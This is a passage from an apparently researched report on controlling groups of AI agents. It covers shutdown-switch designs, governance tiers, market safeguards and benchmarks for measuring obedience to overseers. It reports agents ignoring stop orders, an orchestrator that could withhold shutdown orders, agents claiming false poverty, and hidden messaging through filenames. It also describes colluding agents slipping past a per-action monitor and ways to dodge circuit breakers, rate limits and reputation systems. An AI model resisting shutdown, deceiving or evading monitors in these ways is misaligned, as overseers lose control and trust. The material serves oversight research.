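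Agrawal and colleagues offer this example only as an illustration, because its two governments have separate payoffs. In an example that fits their formal model, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the payoff is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. With σ and β set to 1, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table shows the payoff each agent expects.

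| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, since waiting would be worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to act, and if agent 1 acts, agent 2 prefers to act as well. The only equilibrium is for both to launch their campaigns without asking. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting.

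The proof uses the amount an agent adds to the payoff when the other agent also acts. For agent 1, this is the joint payoff minus the second campaign's value, which equals 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Under agent 1's own beliefs, this amount has a mean of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The mean is well above the threshold, which is half the variance, or 0.16. When agent 1 acts alone, the mean is 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

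The problem disappears if the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs. Agent 2's action then adds the same amount to the payoff of each of agent 1's options, so it can't change their ranking, and a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. A small departure from this sum can break the result. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 has an effective mean of 0.55 when the other acts, so it no longer waits. The battery maker's four researchers, who study separate companies, are closer to the additive case than agents whose work interacts.

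### Whether a coordinator solves the problem

Agrawal and colleagues don't model a hierarchy, but their examples suggest what a coordinator could do. In the cable example, a coordinator that chose for both systems and counted both countries' payoffs equally would end the race between them by making both wait, because that gives the highest total payoff, 12.

The advertising example is less reassuring, because a coordinator with agent 1's beliefs would choose the outcome worth 0.49, in which it scraps the second campaign and asks the manager only about the first. The manager would keep control of the first campaign but lose the chance to run the second. With a coordinator, the group's deference depends on one agent's beliefs, so an overconfident coordinator can make every worker act without deferring.

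A coordinator could instead decide only which agent chooses first, provided the other agent can see that choice and it can't be changed. If agent 1 goes first, its expected payoff is 0.39 from waiting, because agent 2 would then wait too, and −0.10 from acting, because agent 2 would then act too. Agent 1 therefore waits, and both campaigns go to the manager. But if agent 2 goes first, its expected payoff is 0.03 from waiting, because agent 1 would then act, and 0.10 from acting. Agent 2 therefore acts, and so does agent 1.

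Designers could also make deference a fixed priority that agents don't weigh against results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference and keeping the off switch accessible above the task reward, and proves a guarantee that extends to agents that create other agents. That case is closer to an orchestrator starting its own workers than to a group of peers from different developers.

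### One switch or ten

An overseer who can't count on the agents' cooperation needs a switch that works without it. Suppose a group has ten agents and each switch works 95 per cent of the time, independently of any others. A central switch stops all ten agents when it works.

| Outcome | One central switch | Ten separate switches |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that stop | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Probability that all ten stop | 0.95 | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 |
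| Probability that at least nine stop | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Probability that none stop | 0.05 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The average matters when harm grows with the number of agents still running. If each of these agents wastes $100 of computing an hour, the expected loss after a stop order is $50 an hour with either design. But with the central switch, the loss is $1,000 an hour one time in twenty, while with separate switches it is usually nothing or $100.

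The probability that all ten stop matters when one agent left running can do most of the damage or undo the stop, for instance by publishing the stolen document or starting new agents. To stop all ten 95 per cent of the time, each separate switch would have to work 99.5 per cent of the time.

Separate switches have less of an advantage if they fail together. Ten copies of one model may ignore an order for the same reason. If they always obeyed or ignored it together, all ten would stop with probability 0.95 and none with probability 0.05, just as with a central switch. The overseer must also find every switch. If the peers have started two helpers the overseer doesn't know about, even perfect switches on the other agents won't stop the whole group.

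A central switch is weaker if it works by sending an order to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes the order on 95 per cent of the time, and each of ten workers then independently obeys 95 per cent of the time, the probability that all the workers stop is 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.57. An orchestrator that resists shutdown can withhold the order from every worker. A switch outside the orchestrator, which ends every agent's process or withdraws its access to tools, doesn't depend on the orchestrator's cooperation.

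Using both kinds of switch is safer. An overseer who tries a central switch, then the separate ones if it fails, stops all ten agents with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98. With separate switches alone, a second attempt on every agent still running raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.975. Both gains require the failures to be independent, as they might be if messages get lost at random. An agent that ignored the first order so it could finish its task may well ignore the second for the same reason.

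## Where to place authority when agents have one owner or many

The battery maker can build switches only for its own agents. If its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the company can stop only the purchasing agent. Someone still has to set rules for both agents, keep the records and halt a bad deal. Who can do so depends on how many owners the agents have and what those owners have agreed.

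### Three tiers of governance

In the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide groups of agents into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by a marketplace operator. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure and no authority governs them all.

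A system's tier depends on the pair of interacting agents that shares the least governance, so a company's system can drop from the first tier to the third when one of its agents starts dealing with a stranger's agent. The table shows how five controls change as shared governance weakens.

| Control | One organisation | Federated group | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping agents | The owner can stop them all | Each owner stops its own, and the operator can suspend any agent from the platform | Each owner stops its own, and nobody can halt every platform |
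| Tracing a mistake | One log can cover every agent | The members have to join their separate logs | Possible only for agents with a verifiable identity |
| Undoing an action | The owner can restore an earlier state | Requires a cancellation period or the other company's consent | No agreed procedure exists |
| Monitoring the group | The owner can see every agent | The operator can combine the data that members share | Nobody can see the whole group |
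| Testing the group | The owner can test all its agents together | The members have to test their agents jointly | The owner has to guess what other agents will be like |

A contract can replace much of what a company loses when it joins a federated group. For example, the members can agree to sign the records of their own agents' actions, so that an investigator can combine the records and detect later changes. Signing commits a company to its version of events, though it doesn't prove that version is true.

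In an open environment, nobody can make every owner sign such a contract or register its agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An agent's identity is also hard to revoke, because no central body is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

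A company that enters an open environment anyway can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, which keeps the agent controllable but makes it less useful. Or it can let a more capable agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, but this requires shared registers, which are still immature. Reid and colleagues built their framework from published research and conversations with companies, so it shows who could use each control but not how well the controls work.

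### The case for central authority

A single authority can change a rule for every agent at once. If the battery maker bans a supplier, one permission system can block all later purchases from it. Five companies that trade with the same supplier would each have to impose the ban separately.

A single authority can also keep one record of the agents' actions. This helps an investigator find out which agent caused a mistake, but the record doesn't always identify one. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm arises from many individually reasonable actions, so no log would show a decisive step.

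If one organisation is responsible for the whole group of agents, someone can still be held accountable for the outcome. Dismissal and lawsuits don't deter agents, so the penalty has to fall on a person or company. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, cites company law as a precedent, since courts can hold a firm liable without working out each employee's share of the blame.

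The main practical difficulty is workload. If 200 agents each make 30 decisions an hour and a person needs one minute to review each decision, the company needs 100 reviewers. If people review only the riskiest 1 per cent, it needs one. But someone then has to decide beforehand which decisions are risky, and agents will make the other 99 per cent without review. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that people must set safeguards in advance, because agents will often act too fast for people to oversee them in real time.

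There is little experimental evidence on where authority should lie. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee (2025), in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, describe their study as the first direct comparison. They built a group of three agents to classify a question, retrieve an answer and summarise it. They tested the group on 50 reading questions about Wikipedia articles and varied where the system checked the agents' work. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

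| Arrangement | When the system checked the work | Seconds per question | Task completion | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Once, at the end | 22.0 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Distributed | After each agent's step, with retries | 102.4 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid | Less often when confidence in the retrieved text was high | 20.9 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

The distributed version took more than four times as long and completed about as many tasks. With 50 questions, a difference of 0.01 is half a question. The transparency score measures how clearly agents explain their reasoning, and the distributed agents did better on it. The paper's own overview of the three designs instead rates centralised control higher for transparency, because its records are in one place. Clear explanations from each agent are different from a single complete record, and an overseer needs both.

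The experiment provides little evidence about authority, because it changed when the checks happened and not who could direct the agents. It mostly measured task performance. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee conclude that distributed governance is safer and copes better with faults. That conclusion rests on argument rather than test results, because they didn't attack the group, disable an agent or order the agents to stop.

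### The case for distributed authority

If one authority runs everything, its failure affects everyone. An outage at a central marketplace would stop all trade there, while agents that deal directly with each other could continue. Powerful people or a group of agents could also capture the central infrastructure, Tomašev and colleagues warn, and then disable its safeguards or use them as weapons.

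A second argument for distributing authority is that useful knowledge is spread among many parties. The supplier's agent knows which machines are due for repair and which customers can wait, and a central planner would need a constant supply of such details to make equally good decisions. Tomašev and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why many specialised agents may serve people better than one general system. But the argument applies only where information is difficult or risky to share. The battery maker's own workers can report to their orchestrator, while two companies that are bargaining have good reason to hide their limits from each other and from a shared platform.

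The third argument concerns the power of platforms. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), objects that two people's agents usually have to meet on a platform that controls identity, rules and fees and can see everything they do. It proposes tools that would let agents make contracts "without intermediaries".

In this scheme, an agent first turns its user's wishes into a precise security policy. It then negotiates a joint policy with the other agent and chooses or designs a protocol to enforce it. Finally, it gives its user a report they can verify. For example, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision.

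The protocols would rely on two kinds of technology. Programmable cryptography lets parties compute with encrypted data or prove that they carried out a computation correctly, but it is still impractical for many uses. Secure hardware can do similar things today with weaker guarantees, but its users have to trust the manufacturer, so a system without a platform can still depend on a central party.

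Contracts that enforce themselves can also make agents harder to correct. If nobody can cancel a payment, the seller can rely on it, but the buyer's overseer can't reverse it after discovering a mistake. ARIA itself warns that agents with cryptographic skills might use those skills to collude against people.

### A market with central rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose combining central and distributed control. Agents choose their own partners and deals, but only inside a digital market, or sandbox, whose operator admits them, records their actions and can pause trading. Safety tests of individual agents, continuous monitoring and outside regulation add further layers of protection. The layers provide strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

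A fully sealed market would be safest but have little economic value, because its agents couldn't affect anything outside. Every opening that lets an agent order real goods also gives it a way to do harm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to monitor each opening and have people approve consequential actions. Their plan for stopping an agent includes tracing any work it has handed to other agents in the sandbox, so that this work stops too.

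They suggest that such a market may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because regulators can see transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This depends on agents using the channels that the operator monitors, which they may not do. The OpenAI agents, for example, used filenames to post messages to each other.

The proposal also carries a risk of capture, because someone has to run the market. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene, but they leave open how to keep those bodies accountable.

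### What each component does

Mixed schemes combine several components, most of which a company could also use for its own agents.

| Component | What goes in | What it determines | Who runs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and admission | A cryptographic key, proof of the owner's legal identity and safety certificates | Whether an agent may enter and who answers for it | The owner or market operator, with outside certifiers | One owner registers many agents under false identities |
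| Permissions | The agent's role and its owner's limits | Which tools, data and money it may use | The owner, and the operator for actions in the market | The agent relies on an old limit or persuades a more privileged agent to act for it |
| Reputation | Records of past deals and reports from trading partners | Whether others will deal with the agent, and on what terms | The market operator or a shared register | False identities supply praise |
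| Rate limits | Counts of messages, purchases or computing used | How fast an agent may act | The owner or market operator | An owner spreads the activity over many agents |
| Circuit breakers | Signs of trouble across the market, such as a burst of trades | Whether to slow some agents or pause the market | The market operator | Agents stay just below the trigger, or a false alarm stops honest trade |

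Identity matters most because the other components depend on it. If each agent is limited to 100 requests a minute, an owner with 50 identities that aren't known to belong to the same owner can make 5,000. Cryptography alone can't show who owns an identity. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* explains that a blockchain, or shared tamper-resistant ledger, can prove that a certain key signed a transaction but not which person or company holds the key. Someone has to check who holds it, and whoever does becomes an authority that others must trust.

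Permissions usually depend on an agent's role. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would also tie them to audits of how well the agent follows constraints, keeps to the facts and behaves as intended. The weakest result would set the limit, so an agent that follows rules perfectly but invents facts couldn't make large purchases. Random repeat audits would catch agents that got worse after certification. The scheme depends on how accurate its tests are, and an agent might behave better when it detects an audit.

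False identities do the most damage to reputation. Suppose a seller cheats ten buyers, who all complain, and then registers 90 agents that praise it. Its approval rate is 90 per cent. If the register identifies the 90 agents as the seller's and excludes their praise, the rate falls to zero. Even with verified identities, an accurate record can't show that an agent plans to cheat on its first large deal, and Reid and colleagues report that language models give praise too much weight when they summarise such records.

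Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to deposit money before they take on important tasks. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI judge found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a seller gains $10,000 if it cheats undetected and loses only its deposit if caught. If the judge catches half of all cheating, a deposit of $10,000 is enough to cancel the expected gain. If the judge catches a tenth, the deposit has to be $90,000, which could shut out small, honest sellers. The seller might also manipulate the judge.

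A small charge per request can work like a rate limit. At a tenth of a cent each, an agent that sends 200 requests pays 20 cents, while one that requests a slot 30 times a second, as Anthropic's agents did, pays $108 an hour. A rich owner may be willing to pay, so a charge is weaker than a fixed limit.

Circuit breakers can respond in stages, from slowing the busiest agents to pausing all but essential activity until someone has investigated. If agents know that the breaker trips at 1,000 trades a minute, they may learn to stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers hidden and change them. This makes evasion harder, but honest companies can't tell how close they are to a shutdown and can't easily challenge one.

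### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Companies already use some of these components. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers. These examples show that parts of a mixed scheme can operate, but they don't test how well people can stop two companies' agents in the middle of a deal.

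The complete schemes remain proposals. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resists false identities and encourages negative reports, and no procedure for halting agents across several platforms. It is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered such a halt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. Schmidt Sciences lists credential withdrawal, reputation system design and circuit breakers among the problems it wants researchers to work on.

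Direct contracts are at an early stage too. ARIA has nearly £50 million for its programme and plans an arena where some teams build agents and others attack them. The arena will score agents on whether they complete their tasks and whether they follow their security policies. ARIA expects the technology to start at readiness levels 3 to 5, which range from a proof of concept to tests in realistic conditions. It aims for level 7, a prototype that works in its intended setting.

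### One purchase under three schemes

An example from Reid and colleagues shows how the schemes differ. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Suppose the buyer is the battery maker and the agreed price is $15,000.

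In a central scheme, both companies give their requirements to a platform, and one agent run by the platform's operator arranges the whole purchase. The manager corrects the limit on the platform. The operator's agent stops the purchase if it checks the limit again before placing the order. Otherwise, the battery maker has to ask the operator to cancel.

In a distributed scheme, the battery maker's and supplier's agents find each other, check each other's credentials and negotiate directly. They sign a contract that holds the battery maker's money and releases it automatically on proof of delivery. The manager could have stopped the battery maker's agent at any time before it signed, but had no reason to, because the new limit seemed to be in force. After the signing, the battery maker needs the supplier's consent or a court order to cancel the contract.

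In a mixed scheme, the market operator verifies both owners, and the agents then negotiate on their own. Before the deal becomes binding, the market's software compares the price with the buyer's current limit. The $15,000 price exceeds that limit, so the software refers the decision to the manager. If this check doesn't work, either company can still cancel during a 24-hour waiting period.

| Step | Who can halt it: central | Who can halt it: distributed | Who can halt it: mixed |
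|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | The operator | Either company | Either company or the operator |
| Negotiating | The operator | Either company | Either company or the operator |
| Signing | The operator | Either company, until its agent signs | Either company or the operator |
| First 24 hours after signing | The operator | Both companies together, if the contract allows it | Either company or the operator |
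| Delivery | The supplier, by keeping the goods, or the operator | The supplier, by keeping the goods | The supplier, by keeping the goods, or the operator |
| Payment | The operator | Nobody, once the contract has proof of delivery | The operator, during a dispute |

The distributed scheme could prevent the original mistake without a central authority if the battery maker's agent checked its limit again just before signing. The schemes differ more in what happens when nobody has taken that precaution. The mixed scheme lets the most parties halt the purchase, which makes the purchase easier to correct but also easier to obstruct. For example, a supplier could agree to a price and then cancel within 24 hours because it had found a better offer.

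The ranking changes if the operator can't be trusted. Suppose it takes payments from one supplier and hides the others. In the central scheme, the battery maker may never learn that it had a choice. In the mixed scheme, its agent can refuse a poor offer but may still not see the better ones. The distributed scheme avoids this risk because it has no operator.

If a court finds that the supplier is selling stolen servers, a central operator can stop all of the supplier's sales on its platform with one command, and a mixed market can do the same by suspending the supplier's identity. Under the distributed scheme, the court has to reach the supplier itself or every buyer, and an agent that doesn't check for withdrawn credentials will keep buying.

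## Games and simulations that compare the two arrangements

The purchase example compares three schemes in theory. To find out how well people can steer real groups, researchers have to run groups under each arrangement and give them an order partway through. They have built many games and simulations that could serve this purpose, but most have no overseer.

| Kind of test | What it represents | What it can show about controllability | What it leaves out |
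|---|---|---|---|
| Small game with a known equilibrium | A few choices with fixed payoffs | Whether agents have a reason to accept correction | How an order reaches a busy agent |
| Shared-resource game | A group that must limit what it takes | Whether a leader or a new rule changes what members do | Tools, and programs that outlast the order |
| Simulated society | Days or weeks in a town, market or government | Whether agents still follow a rule long after it was made | Cheap repetition, since each run is long |
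| Task benchmark | Work with a right answer | What a correction costs in accuracy, if the test includes one | Usually harm, and any order during the work |
| Sandbox with real tools | A browser, a code store or a desktop | Whether actions really stop | Other people's systems and agents |

In a small game, a researcher can work out the equilibrium in advance and then see whether agents reach it. Examples are the off-switch game and the pricing game in which sellers gain by matching each other's prices. The researcher can also change a single payoff to see whether agents respond to that incentive. But a language model doing real tasks has no table of payoffs, so a game can show that an arrangement gives agents a reason to defer without showing that a group doing real tasks would stop when told to.

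### Shared-resource games

The best-known shared-resource game for language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100.

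In GovSim, the agents are peers with no leader or overseer, and a run lasts up to 12 simulated months. The game measures how long the shared resource lasts, how much the agents take, how evenly they share it and how often they take too much. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, with its groups sustaining the resource to the end in 8 of 15 runs. Those models are now old.

Later versions have added leaders. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with no leader, a fixed leader and an elected one. With eight GPT-4o agents that had been told to be truthful, groups survived for an average of 1.9 out of 6 rounds without a leader, 3.8 with a fixed leader and 4.5 with an elected one. Results under fixed leaders varied widely, from 5.8 rounds when the leader's goal was to benefit the whole group's catch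 to 1.1 when its goal was to beat the others.

The leaders couldn't set anyone's catch, but only they saw the true figures for the stock and each agent's catch. The groups with elections also included four candidates with assigned personalities, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from leadership itself.

Port of Mars, a game in which players share the upkeep of a settlement while collecting points for themselves, gave the opposite result about who should lead. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) reports that groups survived least often under the most group-minded leaders. A selfish leader in this game has a reason to urge everyone else to contribute to the upkeep. The effect of a leader thus depends on the rules of the game, and one game isn't enough to show whether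 central control is better.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) has the cleanest test of changing who holds authority. Five agents write laws as short computer programs, and the game runs those that pass. In the hardest version, the lake can't feed all five. There, 1 of 40 runs reached the end without any agent starving when laws needed a majority vote, compared with 6 of 40 when one agent could enact laws alone. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

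A run could count as a success even if the group had exiled a member, because the measure counted only starvation. The "dictator" was also a member of the group, so the experiment compared two ways for agents to govern themselves and didn't test whether an outside person could correct them. Agents also could not disobey laws, because the software enforced every one.

### Simulated societies

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of about 85 test scenarios that research on simulated societies partly grew out of. Its agents learn by trial and error, and the tests place them in new social situations, often among unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) specifies that the training must produce a decentralised population. Researchers can therefore use Melting Pot to compare ways of training peers, but it wasn't designed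 to compare peers with a team led by an orchestrator.

Concordia applies a similar idea to language models. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) describes the original software library, and *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes its second version. Agents describe in words what they are trying to do. A program called the game master, which uses a language model, decides what happens and sends each agent a description of what that agent observes.

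*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run in Concordia, in which agents had to cooperate with strangers. Copies of the agent under test made up most of the players in some scenarios and a minority in others. The contest showed how well an agent's cooperation carries over to new partners, but not how a group responds to an overseer.

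*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) is closer to the present subject. It uses Concordia to compare communist, socialist and federal governments, with agents in roles such as the treasury and parliament. The game master only reacts to what agents do, and it prevents one agent from forcing another to act without consent. That rule avoids one source of bias in a study of corruption, but a test of forced shutdown would need an exception to it. Any game master must also decide, for example, whether a payment stops when an agent writes that it has cancelled it, so the result may depend on that model's judgement instead of on how payment software works.

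Emergence World, a platform built by the company Emergence AI, gives agents more than 120 tools and runs for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds that ran for 15 days, each with ten agents that could pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. In two of the worlds, all the agents died. The worlds used different language models but arranged authority in the same way, and the published results come from one representative run of each. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) has since built on the platform to study how to enforce rules among agents.

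Long simulations are well suited to finding relapses, since a group may follow a rule on the first day and drop it in the second week. How well a group seems to behave also depends heavily on what is measured. The world of Claude agents had no crimes such as theft or arson, but it had the most verified deception, with 18 cases of agents that claimed to be poor while holding credits. Automatic detection was unreliable. In the world with mixed models, a language model flagged 28 deceptions, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12 from the records.

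Experiments with real users can reveal when people fail to notice that their agents are doing badly, which simulations without people can't show. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a week in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees. Employees with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't notice. An overseer who doesn't notice a problem won't order a correction, even if the agents would have obeyed it.

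### Degrees of Freedom as an algorithm

Task benchmarks provide most of the direct comparisons, including the experiments by Kim and colleagues on accuracy and by Arora and colleagues on refusals. Most of them compare a handful of fixed designs. The Degrees of Freedom framework, which Peng and colleagues published in October 2026, instead has a setting, d, that runs from 0 for central control to 1 for distributed control. It works as follows:

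1. If d is 0, the whole request goes to the centralised system. If d is 1, the whole request goes to the distributed one.
2. For any other value, a coordinator divides the request. It makes small parts, each a single operation, if d is at most 0.5, and larger subtasks if d is above 0.5.
3. Once the earlier results that a part needs are ready, the coordinator chooses a system for it at random. The probability of choosing the distributed system is 2d for small parts and 2d − 1 for larger ones.
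4. The chosen system does the work, and the coordinator combines all the results into an answer.

A request might become six small subtasks when d is 0.25, or two larger ones when d is 0.75. In both cases, each subtask has a 50 per cent chance of going to the distributed system.

The scale jumps just above d = 0.5. At d = 0.5, the parts are small and all of them go to the distributed system. At d = 0.5001, the parts are larger and almost all of them go to the centralised system, because the probability that a part goes to the distributed system has dropped from 1 to 0.0002. At every setting between the ends of the scale, the coordinator divides the request and combines the results, so even a group that sends all its parts to the distributed system has a central planner.

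Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings on five sets of reasoning questions, using one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents. The agents carried over experience from earlier practice on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. For one of the five sets, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the researchers also ran a sixth case in which the agents had practised on other MMLU-Pro questions instead. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

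| Questions | Centralised, d = 0 | d = 0.0001 | Best setting between the ends | Distributed, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.217 | 0.750 | 0.887 (d = 0.9999) | 0.953 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.619 | 0.600 | 0.667 (d = 0.6) | 0.481 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on BBH | 0.662 | 0.824 | 0.856 (d = 0.5) | 0.841 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.839 | 0.848 (d = 0.25 and 0.5001) | 0.643 |
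| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.730 (d = 0.5001) | 0.554 |
| SMFR, a further reasoning set | 0.243 | 0.411 | 0.411 (d = 0.0001) | 0.042 |

An intermediate setting beat both ends in five of the six cases. That count is weak evidence by itself, because 13 of the 15 settings are intermediate, and one of them would come first in 5.2 of six cases on average even if the settings differed only by luck. The size of some gaps is more convincing. On RBench-T, the best intermediate setting scored 0.17 higher than either end.

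The improvement probably didn't come from mixing the two systems. At d = 0.0001, practically every part of the task goes to the centralised system, as at d = 0, but the coordinator divides the task first. Moving from d = 0 to d = 0.0001 raised the score on BBH from 0.217 to 0.750, and it raised the score in four of the other five cases. The best settings for RBench-T and SMFR also use the centralised system almost exclusively, and the best setting for MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH uses only the distributed system. Peng and colleagues agree that the results don't show a benefit from mixing. They think dividing the task likely contributed, but they can't separate its effect from that of changes in how the agents carry out the work and combine the answers.

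The comparison has other weaknesses. Each setting had only two or three runs. The centralised system used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's choices partly random, while the distributed one used 0. The two systems also had different step limits. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy, how much it varied between runs and how the work was spread among the agents, but not how well anyone could correct the group. Testing that would require giving the group a new instruction halfway through and recording how the response changes with d.

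### Sandboxes with real tools

A sandbox lets agents use working software in a sealed environment, so researchers can check what the agents did instead of relying on what they wrote. Schmidt Sciences considers the shortage of realistic, repeatable test environments the main obstacle to research on agents with different owners.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox built on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Researchers choose the agents and their topology, the task, the attack, the defence, the order in which agents act, and the scoring method. They can isolate the effect of one choice by changing it and keeping the rest fixed. For example, moving Qwen3-235B from working alone to a star topology raised the share of harmful browser tasks it carried out from 17 to 36 per cent.

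Testing against a single threat can mislead, as one result shows. A monitor that checked each action separately cut a compromised coding agent's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent, but two colluding agents still succeeded 30 per cent of the time because each action looked harmless by itself.

These tests measure safety and task success, but not obedience to an overseer. ORBIT runs agents one tool call at a time, so a researcher could insert an order between any two actions and record every action that follows. This would show how many turns pass before the agents obey, but not what happens when agents act simultaneously and workers carry on while a slow orchestrator holds up an order.

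### Five measures of controllability

An experiment on controllability needs to record at least five things after an overseer gives an order:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share that comply | The fraction of agents doing what the order requires at a given time |
| Time to compliance | The rounds, actions or minutes between the order and an agent's last action against it |
| Harm before compliance | The total harm from actions against the order during that time |
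| Relapse | The fraction of agents that comply and later break the order |
| Cost to the task | The useful work lost, compared with a group that had the instruction from the start |

An agent can receive an order without complying, so researchers should record receipt and compliance separately. In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, an agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to verify the request. Asking for verification doesn't count as stopping, and the agent still has to respond to the order afterwards. Munirathinam counted the commands agents ran after an order to stop. The two OpenAI models that ignored the order ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task.

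Automatic scoring can misjudge agents' responses. Munirathinam at first searched the agents' final messages for words such as "recuse" to see whether they had noticed the order. The test account's name contained that word, so an agent that had received no order seemed to acknowledge one. In another test, the server displayed a notice asking AI agents to leave. Four Claude Code agents received it with the output of a command they had already sent. All four then withdrew, but a simple count of commands would have recorded them as disobedient.

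Average time to compliance can be misleading when some agents never comply. If one agent obeys at once and four never do, the average time among those that complied is zero, which looks perfect. Reporting the share of agents that had complied after each round is better.

*SecondChance* (2026) measures relapse by counting a correction as undone if a later recorded state reverses it. Among agents that had a plan for fixing an earlier error and did fix it, 13 of 84 later undid the fix on one set of tasks, 4 of 58 on a second and 1 of 26 on a third. The study tested single agents repairing mistakes, but the same measure would work for groups under orders. It can miss a relapse that begins and ends between two recorded states.

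*AGIBenchmark* (2026) measures how much being corrected worsens an agent's results by comparing two runs that end with identical information. In one, the agent has the right information from the beginning, and in the other it starts with an outdated version and receives a correction. In most tasks, the correction arrives before the agent has acted on the old information, but in the software tasks it arrives after the agent has begun to edit files, so the agent has to revise its own work. Tests of groups should include late corrections too, since these require agents to undo work.

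### An invented example with five fishing agents

In an invented example, five agents each catch 10 tonnes of fish per round from a lake like GovSim's. An overseer orders each to halve its catch to leave fish for another village. The test runs for 12 rounds, and every tonne above 5 that an agent catches in a round counts as excess.

In the centralised group, the overseer writes to an orchestrator, which doesn't fish and needs one round to pass the order on. Each of the five agents catches 5 tonnes too much in that round and then obeys, so the total excess is 5 × 5 = 25 tonnes.

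In the distributed group, the agents form a ring, and the overseer writes to one of them. That agent obeys at once, and after each round the agents that have the order pass it to their neighbours. In the first round, four agents overfish by 20 tonnes in total. In the second, two agents overfish by 10 tonnes in total. From the third round on, all the agents obey, so the total excess is 30 tonnes.

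The centralised group does slightly better, but the result depends on when compliance is measured. After one round, one agent in the ring is complying and none in the orchestrator's group are. After two rounds, three agents in the ring are complying, compared with all five in the orchestrator's group.

Now suppose one agent ignores the order and doesn't pass it on:

| Who ignores the order | Agents complying at the end | Excess over 12 rounds |
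|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator | 0 of 5 | 300 tonnes |
| One agent under the orchestrator | 4 of 5 | 80 tonnes |
| The agent in the ring that the overseer wrote to | 0 of 5 | 300 tonnes |
| One of that agent's two neighbours | 4 of 5 | 90 tonnes |
| One of the other two agents in the ring | 4 of 5 | 80 tonnes |

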